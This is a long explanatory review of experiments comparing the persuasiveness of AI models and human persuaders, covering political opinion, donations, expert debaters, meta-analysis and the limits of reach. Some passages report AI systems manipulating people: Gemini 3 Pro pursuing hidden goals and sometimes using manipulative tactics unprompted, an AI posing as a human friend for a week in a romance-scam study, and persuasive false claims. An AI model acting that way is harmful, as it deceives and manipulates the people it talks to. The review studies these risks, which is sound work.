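A year later, *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found a different result. It tested seven models on 19,145 people in two experiments. The first, in August 2025, had 12,988 participants and four models. Conversations with the LLMs raised the share of people who supported a policy on college fees for immigrants by 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a video of 30 to 60 seconds. Claude Sonnet 4 had the largest effect, at 22.4 points. Grok 4 had the smallest, at 18.8, which was still about 5 points more than the video's.

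These figures are changes in the share of people who support the policy, so they can't be compared directly with the 9 pp above, which is movement along a scale. By the same measure, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the teacher's video each raised support for the same policy by about 13 points in the first 2025 experiment. A human video had about the same effect in both experiments, but the LLMs' effect was about 7 points larger in the later one.

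Better models are one likely reason. But the LLM also wrote more in each conversation, typically 614 words in August 2025 compared with 258 in the earlier experiment. The newer models might have done worse if they had been as brief as the old one.

The evidence on the minimum wage is weaker. Because of a technical fault, participants who should have seen an advertisement saw a blank page, so the researchers used a human baseline from their 2025 study. In that study, an advertisement against raising the minimum wage shifted 9.7% of people. Adjusting for differences between the two groups of participants reduced this figure to 5.9 points. The LLMs' effect was 13.6 points, so their lead was 7.7 points with the adjustment and 3.9 without it. About half of the reported lead therefore depends on the adjustment.

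The second experiment, in November 2025, tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, Gemini 3 and Grok 4 on 6,157 people and included no human messages. Chen and colleagues left them out because the earlier models had done better than the video. The randomised comparisons with a human message therefore covered only four of the seven models and only one issue.

The second experiment showed how much an LLM's instructions can matter. GPT-5 shifted 20.4% of people when the researchers simply told it to be persuasive, but 11.0% when they told it to concentrate on information. That gap is larger than the LLMs' lead over the immigration video. Telling Claude Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on information seemed to help slightly. A comparison that gave every model the same instructions could easily underrate one of them.

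None of these experiments shows that an LLM is a better persuader than a person, because a video, like the leaflet in the road-charge example, can't hold a conversation. To test that, researchers need to compare LLMs with people who also persuade through live conversation, as Hackenburg and colleagues did with experts.

### What the average of seven studies can tell us

A meta-analysis combines the results of several studies, which can help when each one is too small to be conclusive. Hölbling and colleagues combined 12 results from seven studies with 17,422 participants in total. They measured the difference between AI and people in each result as Hedges' g, the difference in average outcomes divided by the standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. A positive value means the AI did better.

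The average was 0.02, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.048 to 0.093. If opinions have a standard deviation of 25 points on a scale from 0 to 100, that is an AI lead of 0.5 pp, with an interval from −1.2 to 2.3. This is strong evidence that the average of these studies is close to zero. It would also settle whether AI is more persuasive than people if the 12 results were repeated measurements of the same thing, but they measure very different things:

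| Feature | What the 12 results include |
|---|---|
| AI model | GPT-3 or 3.5 (5 results), GPT-4 models (4), Claude 3.5 or 3.7 (3) |
| Format | Single messages (7), conversations (5) |
| Outcome | Quiz answers, opinions, intentions, ratings of how effective a message seemed |
| Human side | Quiz persuaders, debate opponents, videos and advertisements, written messages and stories |

The results varied by much more than chance would explain, so their average can mislead. Suppose AI is 5 percentage points more persuasive than people in live conversations but 5 points less persuasive when writing moving stories. Averaging one study of each would give a difference of zero, which would be wrong for both. The narrow confidence interval measures the uncertainty in the average and is little guide to how far the effect in a particular setting may be from it.

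Only three of the 12 results in the meta-analysis compare an AI with a person in live conversation, one from the quiz and two from the GPT-4 debates. Seven of the 12 come from studies already described here, by Bai, Salvi, Liu, Chen and their colleagues, so treating the meta-analysis as separate evidence would count most of its results twice.

Hölbling and colleagues tried to explain why the results varied. They found that AI did relatively better in conversations than in single messages, which is plausible. But their analysis also implied that GPT-3 was more persuasive than GPT-4 after allowing for the format and the subject, which is hard to believe. Their statistical model estimated six numbers from 12 results, so it may be fitting chance features of individual studies.

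The researchers' search ended on 22 May 2025, so it missed the 2026 paper by Chen, Kalla and Le and the tests against expert persuaders. It also covered only papers with words such as "persuasion" and "AI" in their titles. The researchers excluded another 38 papers that didn't meet their standards for study design and four that lacked the necessary data. These strict rules made each result more reliable but left few to combine.

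Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, sees a trend across the meta-analysis and the newer studies, with AI first catching up with ordinary people and then overtaking experts. Hölbling and colleagues found a hint of the catching-up. When they added the studies in order of date, the average began slightly in favour of people and moved towards zero. However, the later studies also used more conversations, so better models may not be the reason for the shift.

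The two papers by Chen and colleagues are better evidence that AI has improved, because both used the same policy, the same recruitment website and similar kinds of human message for comparison. But the newer LLMs wrote more than twice as much as the older ones. To measure the improvement in the models themselves, researchers would have to test old and new ones side by side, with the same length limit.

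## What happened when the human persuaders were experts?

People who persuade professionally or competitively are harder rivals for an AI system than ordinary adults or recorded advertisements, and until a few years ago they were still more persuasive than AI systems. In 2019, IBM's Project Debater, a system built for formal debates, faced the debater Harish Natarajan in San Francisco. Noam Slonim of IBM later said in Scientific American's *AI Can Now Debate with Humans and Sometimes Convince Them, Too* that the system had performed decently on 80 topics, judged by a human audience, but was "somewhat inferior on average" to expert debaters.

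### GPT-4 against political consultants

By late 2023, an LLM could roughly match professionals at writing short political messages. In *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts*, Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) recruited eight American political consultants. They asked the consultants and GPT-4 to argue, in fewer than 200 words, for or against three statements: that vaccine mandates are a good response to pandemics, that deportations are a good solution to illegal immigration, and that US elections are rigged. They told GPT-4 to aim for 187 words, the average length of the consultants' messages. The 4,955 participants, about half Democrats and half Republicans, read either one message on each subject or no messages.

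The table shows how many percentage points GPT-4 was ahead of the consultants:

| Subject | Left-leaning message | Right-leaning message |
|---|---|---|
| Rigged elections | +0.9 | +4.1 |
| Deportations | −0.1 | +3.4 |
| Vaccine mandates | +1.5 | +6.3 |

None of the differences in the left-hand column was statistically significant. All three in the right-hand column were, but the one for deportations was no longer significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

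All eight consultants were Democrats, because the researchers had trouble recruiting conservatives. The consultants did not obviously put less effort into the right-leaning messages, which were about as long as the others, but they may have been worse at arguing for things they did not believe. The left-hand column is therefore the fairer comparison, and in it neither the consultants nor the AI was clearly more persuasive.

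Even that comparison rests on three consultants' messages for each position, so one weak message could have shifted a result noticeably. The researchers add that consultants often work in teams for weeks and may rarely write messages of this length. Suspicion of AI probably didn't make GPT-4's messages less persuasive, since a quarter of the people who read only the consultants' messages thought an AI had written them.

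### Five groups of people against six AI models

In their 2025 experiments without human persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI was more persuasive in conversation than in a 200-word message, by 41% for GPT-4o and 52% for GPT-4.5.

Hackenburg and colleagues ran the main test of AI against experts in conversation from October 2025 to May 2026. Its four experiments included 18,978 conversations, 6,923 targets and 295 human persuaders. The AI persuaders were Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.6, ChatGPT-4o, GPT-5.4, Grok 4.20 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

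The first three experiments measured opinions on ten UK policy positions, such as keeping the monarchy, raising the state pension age and returning the Parthenon Marbles. All the persuaders shared one control group, which chatted with ChatGPT-4o about a neutral topic.

The first experiment included three groups of people:

- **Ordinary adults.** These 132 people, recruited online to resemble the UK population, had no preparation.
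- **Tournament winners.** Over three weeks and four rounds, 1,154 adults held 9,475 conversations, and the most persuasive advanced each time. The researchers invited roughly the top tenth, and 87 took part.
- **Elite debaters.** All 56 had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They had competed for nearly nine years on average, and four were world champions.

In the second experiment, 43 of the debaters returned after coaching. The third used 19 canvassers from a UK fundraising firm, who had typically each held about 10,000 conversations on the job.

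The experts had good financial reasons to try. Besides the prizes of up to £1,000, the tournament winners and debaters received up to about £15 per conversation, depending on how persuasive they were compared with the AI; someone half as persuasive got £7.50. The canvassers had no such bonus but earned far more per hour.

| Persuader | Persuasive effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adults | 4.7 pp | 3.3 to 6.1 |
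| Professional canvassers | 6.9 pp | 5.4 to 8.5 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 pp | 5.8 to 8.7 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 pp | 6.8 to 9.7 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 pp | 7.7 to 11.8 |
| AI | about 14 pp | |

The AI was about three times as persuasive as ordinary adults and 1.7 times as persuasive as the debaters before coaching. The coached debaters came closest to the AI, trailing it by 4.1 percentage points. The AI was ahead on all ten policies, by 3.0 to 9.6 points, and in nearly every group of targets the researchers examined. Its lead was somewhat larger among people who knew less about the policy.

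The human groups performed more similarly than their credentials might suggest. The debaters did only about 1 percentage point better than the tournament winners, even though they had chosen the topics and spent about eight paid hours researching them. The canvassers did no better than the tournament winners, perhaps because their usual work depends on being face to face.

Rare talent may also explain only part of the tournament winners' advantage. They were 2.5 pp more persuasive than ordinary adults. But if adults' true effects have a standard deviation of 0.7 pp, as the pooled estimate suggests, even a perfectly chosen top tenth would be only 1.2 pp more persuasive than average. The rest of the difference would have to come from something else, such as the winners' practice, higher pay and four days' notice of the topics.

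Hackenburg and colleagues made 318 estimates of how persuasive individual people were in the first two experiments, counting returning debaters twice. After shrinkage, which corrects for luck, the highest estimate was 9.9 pp, about 4 points below the AI's. Without shrinkage, three estimates were significantly above the AI's. Chance alone would produce far fewer than the 16 or so that the researchers use for comparison, because that number assumes everyone was exactly as persuasive as the AI, and most people were much less persuasive.

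Chance alone could easily produce three high scores out of 318. Participants averaged between about 8 and 25 conversations each, depending on their group, which is too few to rule out an exceptional persuader among them. But the data show that such people must be rare, even among champion debaters.

### Coaching the debaters

People have become better at some board games by studying AI systems that beat them. To test whether people can learn persuasion from AI in the same way, Hackenburg and colleagues gave the returning debaters two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. The debaters could practise against the AI and read its instructions. They could also reread their own earlier conversations, see how far each target's views had shifted, and see what the AI would have said at any point.

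This was the first feedback the debaters had received on how persuasive they were, and it led them to write 19% longer messages and make 54% more fact-checkable claims per conversation. But in a direct comparison with their earlier performance, their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 pp (confidence interval −0.5 to 2.5), so the coaching may have helped a little or not at all. Since the debaters also had more time to research the same ten policies, any improvement might not be due to the tool.

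Eight hours of training is short compared with the years these people had spent learning to debate. Months of practice with the same feedback might achieve more, but nobody has tried it.

### Slowing the AI down

The second experiment also handicapped the AI. Hackenburg and colleagues made one version of it write at about the debaters' length and speed.

Slowing the replies was easy, but the models were bad at keeping to a word count. The researchers therefore adjusted the requested length every day:

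next target = (E − p × M) ÷ (1 − p)

E is the debaters' average reply length, M is the AI's average so far, and p is the share of planned conversations already completed. The debaters averaged 54 words, so if the AI had averaged 60 halfway through, its next target would be (54 − 0.5 × 60) ÷ 0.5 = 48 words. By the end, the AI had averaged 51 words per reply, with a delay of about 92 seconds.

These limits reduced the AI's lead over the coached debaters from 4.1 to 0.0 percentage points. They may have been slightly too strict, because under them the coached debaters wrote about ten more words per message than the AI.

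An AI limited to human speed tied with champion debaters, who had by then done about 16 hours of paid research and eight hours of coaching. Its effect was about 9.7 percentage points, roughly twice that of ordinary adults. Speed can therefore explain the unrestricted AI's lead over the debaters, but probably not all of its lead over ordinary adults, who may have known less about the policies.

The results for the consultants' messages are consistent with this. GPT-4 had to write about as much as the consultants did, and it had no clear advantage when they argued for their own side.

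The researchers limited length and speed together, so we don't know how much each mattered. Targets who talked to the slowed AI rated its arguments as weaker and said they had learned less. Both ratings fell by about 12 points out of 100, while ratings of how much they enjoyed the conversation and felt understood fell by 6 or 7. This suggests the main loss was information. However, a 92-second wait could make people lose interest, and an AI that wrote short messages instantly might have done better.

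### Did the AI win by making more claims?

Hackenburg and colleagues think the AI won largely because it could fit more facts into a conversation. They used software to pick out every checkable claim and found that the AI made about 37 per conversation. The slowed AI made about 12. The debaters made about 3 before coaching and between 4 and 5 afterwards.

Groups that made more claims were more persuasive. The number of claims, on a logarithmic scale, accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect between groups. On this scale, going from 3 claims to 6 counts as much as going from 20 to 40, so each extra claim matters less when there are already many.

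That 89% is based on a handful of group averages, and the groups differed in more than the claims they made. The debaters knew more than the ordinary adults, prepared for longer and stood to earn more, and any of these differences could have made them both more factual and more persuasive.

A rough calculation shows where the explanation works and where it struggles. If we draw a line from the uncoached debaters to the unrestricted AI, each doubling of the number of claims adds about 1.5 pp. The line then predicts how persuasive the other two groups should have been:

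| Persuader | Claims per conversation | Predicted effect | Actual effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coached debaters | 4.6 | 9.3 pp | 9.7 pp |
| Slowed AI | 12 | 11.4 pp | 9.7 pp |

The prediction for the coached debaters is close to the observed result. Coaching may have seemed to achieve so little because going from 3 claims to 4.6 is predicted to add only about 1 percentage point, which the experiment was too small to detect reliably.

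The slowed AI fits this pattern less well, because it made more than twice as many claims as the coached debaters but was no more persuasive. Claims may persuade less when squeezed into a 51-word message than when explained, or the debaters may have had another skill that made up for making fewer claims. Some of the mismatch could also be due to chance.

The researchers' own analysis shows the same tension. They tested whether having a human persuader still made a difference after accounting for the number of claims. Humans were 0.9 pp less persuasive than an AI making the same number of claims when the data excluded the slowed AI, and 1.4 pp more persuasive when the data included it. Neither difference was statistically significant.

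The 2025 experiments provide better evidence about cause because Hackenburg and colleagues randomly assigned LLMs to different persuasion strategies. LLMs told to provide facts and evidence were 2.29 percentage points more persuasive than LLMs told only to be as persuasive as they could. The instruction caused this difference, but it could have changed the tone or structure of the replies as well as the number of facts.

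To isolate the effect of claims, researchers could give an AI the same word limit in every conversation and randomly vary how many facts it uses. They could also give debaters a list of ready-made facts to send.

### True and false claims

Software also checked the claims against web searches. Some of the AI models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders and others were far less accurate, so lying doesn't explain why the AI won. But the AI didn't need to be accurate to win, since inaccurate claims were linked to changes of opinion about as strongly as accurate ones, and targets barely noticed the false ones.

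The quiz takers who caught Claude arguing for wrong answers became less willing to follow it. They could catch it because they were confident of the right answers. Someone chatting about the state pension age is unlikely to spot a wrong figure, and doesn't have time to look up many of the 37 claims made in a quarter of an hour.

The number of claims matters as well as their accuracy. An AI that made 37 claims in a conversation and got 90% of them right would still make nearly four false ones, more than all the checkable claims a debater made before coaching.

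In the 2025 experiments, the training methods and instructions that made LLMs more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. A campaign that tested different versions of an AI and kept the one that won the most votes could therefore mislead people without intending to.

Hackenburg and colleagues argue that the accuracy of an AI persuader should be judged against the persuasion it replaces, much of which is selective or misleading. By that standard, an AI that makes some errors could leave voters better informed than a dishonest leaflet would. The study's debaters and canvassers are an imperfect guide to what an AI would replace, since a real campaign might use less careful people.

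Other researchers can repeat the statistical analysis, but they can't recheck most of the claims because only 24 example conversations are public. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that supported the study, does not allow transcripts to be shared with third parties, since they often contain personal data and someone could use them to train more persuasive AI.

### Asking for money

The fourth experiment tested persuasion by measuring donations instead of opinions, which was closer to the canvassers' job. Their firm had raised £824,297 for Save the Children from 22,583 donors between 2016 and 2023. Eighteen of its canvassers competed with Claude Opus 4.6, the most persuasive model in the earlier experiments. After the conversation, each target could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity.

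The AI raised donations by 21.3 percentage points, or about 21p per person, and the canvassers raised them by 6.6 points, or about 7p. The widely repeated "nearly three times" figure comes from an earlier version of the paper, released in June 2026, which reported effects of 17.2 and 6.4 points. In that version, the canvassers' confidence interval started at zero, so their effect may have been very small.

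In the petition experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that facts about an issue changed people's opinions more than their actions. For the donation test, they changed strategy and told the AI to explain what a gift would achieve in practice.

The number of claims may therefore not explain why the AI raised more money. Targets rated the AI above the canvassers on all seven persuasion techniques the researchers asked about, including six it had not been told to use. The gaps were among the largest for helping people plan how they would act and for building up from small commitments to larger ones. But these ratings are weak evidence of what worked, because someone who enjoyed a conversation and then gave money might rate everything about it more highly.

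In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an article for the research organisation Forethought, Linch (2026) accepts that the AI systems beat experts in these experiments but thinks the donation finding is substantially overstated, because the canvassers were asking for fractions of a pound. The firm's own record supports this objection, since its donors had given an average of about £36 each, from their own money rather than from a bonus they had just received. The skill needed to raise £36 may have little to do with getting someone to give another 20p.

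Hackenburg and colleagues agree that the stakes were low and say that results might differ for large or recurring donations. But the stakes were equally low for the AI and the canvassers, and the test used the charity the canvassers knew best. The test is good evidence that the AI was better at raising small sums by text.

### Five to ten months later

In September 2026 the researchers invited all the targets to answer again, typically ten months after the conversations in the first two experiments and about five months after those in the last two.

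Most of the persuasive effect had disappeared. The AI's effect on opinions had fallen to 1.9 pp and the human persuaders' to 0.4 pp. The AI was still ahead, but the 1.5 pp difference would be hard to notice outside a very large study. The ratio between the two effects, nearly five to one, means little because the human effect was so close to zero.

Targets from the donation experiment received a new £1 bonus, and the researchers could no longer detect any effect on how much they gave.

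The decline fits earlier results. In 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month. By contrast, some of the doorstep conversations Broockman and Kalla studied had effects that lasted at least three or four months, though their immediate effects were often smaller. Nobody has compared deep canvassers with an AI over the same period.

The researchers had not originally planned the follow-up, and only some people answered, so its exact figures are less reliable than the immediate ones. The study also tested only a single conversation, which is an unusual way to use an AI that could contact the same person every week.

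### Was the contest fair to the humans?

The chat software probably held the human persuaders back. They could not paste text, or type while the target was writing. The debaters produced about 34 words a minute, including time spent reading and thinking, so a reply as long as the AI's would have taken them more than eight minutes. Typing faster could not have closed that gap, but pasting might have, since a campaign volunteer with a good library of prepared answers could send 300 words in a few seconds.

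Hackenburg and colleagues reasonably blocked pasting to keep out AI-written text, but the ban also ruled out debaters using prepared text, who may be the most promising human opponents. Researchers could test such debaters by letting them write their own material in advance under supervision and then load it into the chat software.

The AI's instructions also gave it an advantage. They came from the 2025 experiments, which had compared strategies on British adults discussing British politics, a group much like the later study's targets. If a basic instruction had reduced the AI's effect by the same 2.29 pp here, its lead over the coached debaters would have been about 1.8 pp rather than 4.1. That estimate is uncertain because newer models can respond differently to instructions. Chen, Kalla and Le found that GPT-5 became less persuasive when told to concentrate on information, so the same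 approach may have made GPT-5.4 less persuasive too.

The humans also had some advantages. The debaters picked the topics, and the coaching tool showed them the AI's instructions. Targets assigned to a human persuader sometimes waited longer for one to become free, but the researchers found that this did not affect the AI's lead.

All the persuasion took place in writing, which may suit an AI better than a canvasser. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge this, but cite research in which political videos were only slightly more persuasive than text, and an experiment in which skilled, non-judgmental listening did not make video conversations more persuasive. We can't infer from either finding how persuasive a canvasser would be on a doorstep, where the target can see who is asking, compared with an AI.

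The persuaders and targets were also strangers. The researchers note that messages from a friend or a doctor can be unusually effective, and that the AI's advantage may not hold against persuaders the target already trusts.

They also say that experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians might do better than the experts they tested. Salespeople who work by live chat would be an especially good test, because they persuade in writing every day, while the debaters had only about five practice conversations before facing the AI.

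## Do results from paid chats between strangers carry over to ordinary life?

In the study of expert persuaders, researchers paid British adults to discuss policies with a stranger by text. Outside a study, the persuader is often someone the target knows. The two may meet in person or keep talking for weeks, and nobody pays the target to read the replies. If these differences weakened human and AI persuaders equally, the AI would still be ahead. Differences that help one side more than the other matter most for the comparison.

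### Friends and acquaintances

Some of the best evidence on persuasion between people who know each other comes from text messages reminding friends to vote. Before the 2018 US midterm elections, about 5,000 people sent these reminders through an app called Outvote, which randomly skipped about 5% of the contacts each user listed. In *Assessing the Effects of Friend-to-Friend Texting on Turnout*, Schein, Vafa and colleagues (2021) used voter records to compare turnout among the skipped contacts with turnout among the rest.

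Many users stopped before the end of their lists, and some went back and texted people the app had skipped. As a result, whether someone got a text depended on the app for only about a quarter of the 27,464 voters in the main analysis. Turnout was 2.1 percentage points higher among people the app had not skipped. Since that difference must have come from this quarter, the researchers estimated that a friend's text raised turnout in this group by 8.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 15.3).

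Mass texts from organisations raise turnout by an average of only 0.44 percentage points, according to a meta-analysis that Schein and colleagues cite. Better writing is unlikely to explain why friends' texts had a larger effect, because about 98% of them were the app's default text or a minor variant of it. The researchers suggest that people respond to a personal appeal, trust a sender they know, or don't want to disappoint a friend. However, the two figures come from different experiments with different voters.

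In a later experiment with the same app, Schein, Blei and Green estimated a smaller effect of 2.2 pp in the 2020 presidential election, with an interval from −2.3 to 6.7. The effect is therefore unlikely to have been as large as in 2018, and there may have been none. Turnout was at a record high in 2020, so there were fewer people a reminder could influence.

Friends probably have some advantage over strangers, but we don't know how large it is or whether it would outweigh an AI system's skill. Getting someone to vote by reminding them is compliance rather than persuasion, and a friend who can do that may not be able to change whom they vote for. A direct test would randomly assign people to get the same message from a friend, an unfamiliar volunteer or an AI. It could also include friends who use AI to write their messages, since they might combine its knowledge with the recipient's existing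 trust in them.

### Writing, speech and meeting in person

Text probably suits an LLM better than it suits most people. Roghanizad and Bohns found that people are far more likely to agree to a request made face to face than to one made by email. A chatbot can't make a stranger feel awkward about walking away from it.

Text can still work well for some purposes. Campaigners have long regarded face-to-face canvassing as the best way to raise turnout. In *Mobilizing peripheral partisan voters*, Shaw, Dun and Heise tested canvassing, texts, mail and phone calls among evangelical Christian voters in three California districts in 2018. Texting raised turnout, as did any other form of contact followed by a text in late October. But a reminder only has to reach someone who already means to vote, so this is weak evidence that texts can do harder things, such as change that person's mind about a candidate.

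The AI's lead over human experts could shrink in spoken conversation, where it would lose most of its speed advantage. In the study of expert persuaders, the AI's replies averaged 294 words, which would take about two minutes to say at an ordinary rate of about 150 words a minute. The debaters could speak much faster than they typed. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited an AI to the debaters' typing speed and message length, it only tied with the coached debaters.

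A spoken contest might not end in a tie, however. The AI could still fit more facts into each minute, but the debaters have spent years learning to speak persuasively and could respond to a listener's tone of voice. Researchers would have to run the experiment with speech to find out which advantage matters more.

### A week with the same partner

A single conversation is a poor model of a friendship or of daily chatbot use. In the dataset *Talk2AI* (2026), participants each discussed one subject, such as climate change or health misinformation, with the same LLM over four weeks. Researchers randomly assigned each person to one of four LLMs, so the data can show how trust and opinions develop with different models, but not whether they would develop differently with a human partner.

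*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) is the main comparison of people and AI over more than one conversation. It studies romance scams, in which criminals befriend people online to defraud them. In the study, 22 volunteers each exchanged messages with two partners for seven days. They thought both were people, but one was an AI system built mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The human partners worked at a university and had six hours of training. All the conversations were platonic.

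At the end of the week, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. Volunteers complied with 46% of the AI's requests, compared with 18% of the human partners' requests. They also reported trusting the AI more and sent it most of their messages.

With only 22 volunteers, these percentages represent about ten people who complied with the AI and four who complied with the human. The probability that chance alone would produce a gap at least this large depends on how many people complied with both. It is about 3% if all four people who complied with the human also complied with the AI, and about 18% if none of them did. Another ten people enrolled but withdrew before the end, mostly for lack of time or interest.

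The human baseline was weak too. There were at most 22 human partners, so one or two dull ones could have lowered the human result noticeably. Gressel and colleagues acknowledge that real criminals have far more practice and stronger motives than university staff. The requests also differed. The human partners recommended a puzzle app and the AI recommended a productivity app, each with a different reason for installing it, and some volunteers may have found one app more useful.

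The study is better evidence that an AI can pass as a friendly person for a week. Some volunteers had moments of doubt, but nearly all of them decided their partner was human. When the researchers revealed that one partner had been an AI, 20 of the 22 correctly identified which one. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight, though some volunteers may have had suspicions they hadn't taken seriously.

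Longer contact doesn't always make an AI more persuasive. In the quiz experiment with paid persuaders, Claude's lead over people shrank as the quiz went on, mostly because quiz takers became less willing to follow it when it argued for wrong answers. They had repeated chances to catch Claude being wrong. The volunteers in the romance-scam study had a week of pleasant conversation before their partner asked for anything, so they had less reason to become suspicious. Whether an AI gains or loses influence over time may depend on how often people can check what it tells them.

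### When more is at stake

Installing a free app takes little effort, and a target in the donation experiment could give away at most £1. People asked for their savings would probably take longer to decide and might consult their family or a bank. That would make persuasion harder for both humans and AIs, though perhaps not equally. An AI that wins by producing many facts quickly might lose some of its advantage if the target had a week to check them, but a human who relies on the awkwardness of refusing might lose even more.

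We can't predict the result from changes in opinion either, because these predicted action poorly in the petition experiments. Hackenburg and colleagues list voting, large or recurring donations and compliance with public-health policy as outcomes that still need testing.

### Different subjects and countries

Most of the experiments comparing LLMs with people used British or American participants and questions about politics. Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested manipulation more widely, in separate studies of public policy, finance and health in the UK, the US and India. All 10,101 participants either talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal, or read information cards that favoured one side.

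In the finance studies, people divided an imaginary sum, such as $1,000, between a safe fund and a risky one. After talking to Gemini or reading the cards, they could change the split and then divide a small bonus between the same funds. In the health studies, they chose between two food supplements and could give up some of their bonus for a trial supply. In the policy studies, they could sign a petition and donate some of their bonus to a campaigning organisation. The researchers had invented the funds, supplements and organisations, and told participants so afterwards.

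Compared with the cards, Gemini was most effective on finance, less so on policy and least effective on health. It may have done best on finance because conversation helps people understand an unfamiliar investment. Participants found Gemini more repetitive and less knowledgeable on health, where Akbulut and colleagues think its safety training may have made it more cautious.

But the cards differed too. The health cards claimed to contain reviews from focus groups and influenced people more than the other cards did, so the comparison may overstate how much worse Gemini did on health.

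Participants' choices also differed by country in all 12 of the researchers' tests, which covered four outcomes for each of three topics. Most of the differences involved India, which differed significantly from the other two countries in 22 of 24 comparisons. On policy and health, Indian participants were more likely to give up money or agree to take some other action, but less likely to strengthen an existing belief. Whether they appear easier or harder to influence on these topics therefore depends on whether a study measures actions or beliefs.

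These tests don't show whether Gemini was more or less persuasive in India. The researchers combined the experimental conditions when they compared countries, without subtracting the result for people who read the cards. If Indian participants were more willing to donate regardless of what they had read, the tests would detect a difference even if Gemini's effect was the same everywhere. The policies also varied by country. Indian participants, for example, considered replacing farm subsidies with cash payments. Researchers would need to compare AI and human persuaders within each country to learn whether culture changes the AI's lead.

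### What human manipulators would add

Akbulut and colleagues had no human persuaders, so we can't tell which of their results are specific to AI. If people given the same hidden goals as Gemini had also done best on finance and worst on health, the likely cause would be the subjects or the cards rather than anything about Gemini.

Gemini sometimes used manipulative tactics when nobody had told it to. A human group would also show whether campaigners trying to win the same argument use more or fewer of these tactics. If they use more, replacing them with Gemini could reduce the manipulation that voters meet, even if Gemini changed more minds.

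Such an experiment would be hard to run ethically. Researchers would have to ask people to manipulate strangers, which might distress the manipulators as well as the targets, as Milgram's experiments distressed many of the men who thought they were giving shocks. The manipulators could also improvise in ways researchers didn't approve, and after the study ends they may use what they practised. An LLM can misbehave too, but researchers can test its instructions thousands of times before any participant uses it.

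The best manipulators are especially hard to study because no ethics committee is likely to let researchers hire working fraudsters. The human baseline would therefore come from amateurs and would probably be too low. Gressel and colleagues, who used university staff, had this problem.

A milder version seems feasible. Researchers could give salespeople a hidden goal but tell them not to deceive anyone, as in one of Gemini's two conditions. This would require little more of the salespeople than their ordinary work does. Invented products, small bonuses and a full explanation afterwards would limit the harm, as they did in the original experiments. In the quiz experiment, researchers already paid people to argue for wrong answers, so some forms of human deception can be studied when little depends on the outcome.

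### Who takes part, and who keeps reading?

Everyone in these experiments had agreed to join a study, so the results can't show how the AI would do with people who would never volunteer to discuss politics with a stranger. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the AI was significantly more persuasive than humans in 45 of the 49 groups of targets they examined, and that it already led in people's first sessions. This makes it less likely that the result depends on one type of participant or on people who took part many times.

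Those who did volunteer were willing to keep talking. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, people could leave after two turns and still be paid, but conversations in which the AI tried to persuade them averaged seven turns and nine minutes. In the later study, conversations averaged 6.5 turns with an AI and 4.7 with a coached debater. An AI that replied at about the debaters' speed still averaged 6.4 turns, so their slow replies don't explain the difference.

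So an AI seems at least as good as a champion debater at keeping a willing person's attention, but this doesn't show that it can get that attention in the first place. Someone who receives an unexpected text about road charges can delete it unread, however persuasive the conversation would have been.

### Does skill matter more than reach?

In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (2026), Felix Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, accepts that AI systems are persuasive in experiments and make persuasion much cheaper. But he calls persuasiveness the "easy" part. He argues that AI's influence will be limited because getting people's attention is difficult and changing opinions they already hold is harder still.

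Chen and colleagues came to a similar conclusion in 2025. They estimated a low cost per voter persuaded, but thought LLMs were unlikely to be a substantial threat to democracy at the time because it was hard to get large numbers of people to talk to one.

A persuader's total influence depends on both reach and skill:

votes gained = people contacted × share who take part × persuasive effect

In this invented example, the road-charge campaign considers three ways to win votes:

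| Persuader | People contacted | Share who take part | Effect on those who do | Votes gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canvassers at the door | 2,000 | 50% | 10 pp | 100 |
| AI system texting strangers | 50,000 | 1% | 14 pp | 70 |
| Chatbot that voters already use | 40,000 | 100% | 1 pp | 400 |

The AI that texts strangers is the most persuasive in each conversation but gains the fewest votes, because only 1% of people reply. The chatbot has a fourteenth of the effect on each person but gains almost six times as many votes. The texting AI would gain another 70 votes if its effect doubled to 28 percentage points, or if its reply rate doubled to 2%.

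Hackenburg and colleagues accept much of this argument. They cite work by their co-author Ben Tappin to argue that exposure can matter more than persuasiveness in mass persuasion, because pieces of digital content differ far more in how many people see them than in how much they persuade each person. They also expect online platforms to make it harder for AI accounts to contact people, for example by checking users' identities.

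Reaching many people isn't enough, though, if the messages have no effect. The advertising programme against Donald Trump that Aggarwal and colleagues studied aimed months of messages at voters who seemed persuadable, but on average it had no effect on turnout.

The main reply to Simon is that many people already give AI their attention. Hackenburg and colleagues note that hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots each week, sometimes about politics, and that social media users ask AI systems to join public arguments. A chatbot doesn't have to interrupt someone who has just asked it a question, and it can talk to a very large number of people at once, at any hour. Campaigns are also reportedly using AI for two-way text conversations with voters, though this is a less promising route.

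This reply applies most strongly to whoever controls a popular chatbot. A campaign can't normally make ChatGPT argue for a road charge when a voter asks about traffic, so it still has to find its own audience, while the company that runs the chatbot already has one. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that AI companies could tilt political contests by deciding which positions their models will argue for, even if every campaign had equal access to the models. A slight bias might be enough to do this, as in the last row of the table, and users would have little reason to notice it.

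AI isn't always cheaper than human persuaders. Members of criminal groups told Gressel and colleagues in 2024 and 2025 that expense was the main obstacle to fully automating their scams, because trafficked workers still cost less than LLMs. Falling prices may have changed this since. All 34 people interviewed in that period said workers used ChatGPT every day, so AI was already helping human persuaders when it was still too expensive to replace them.

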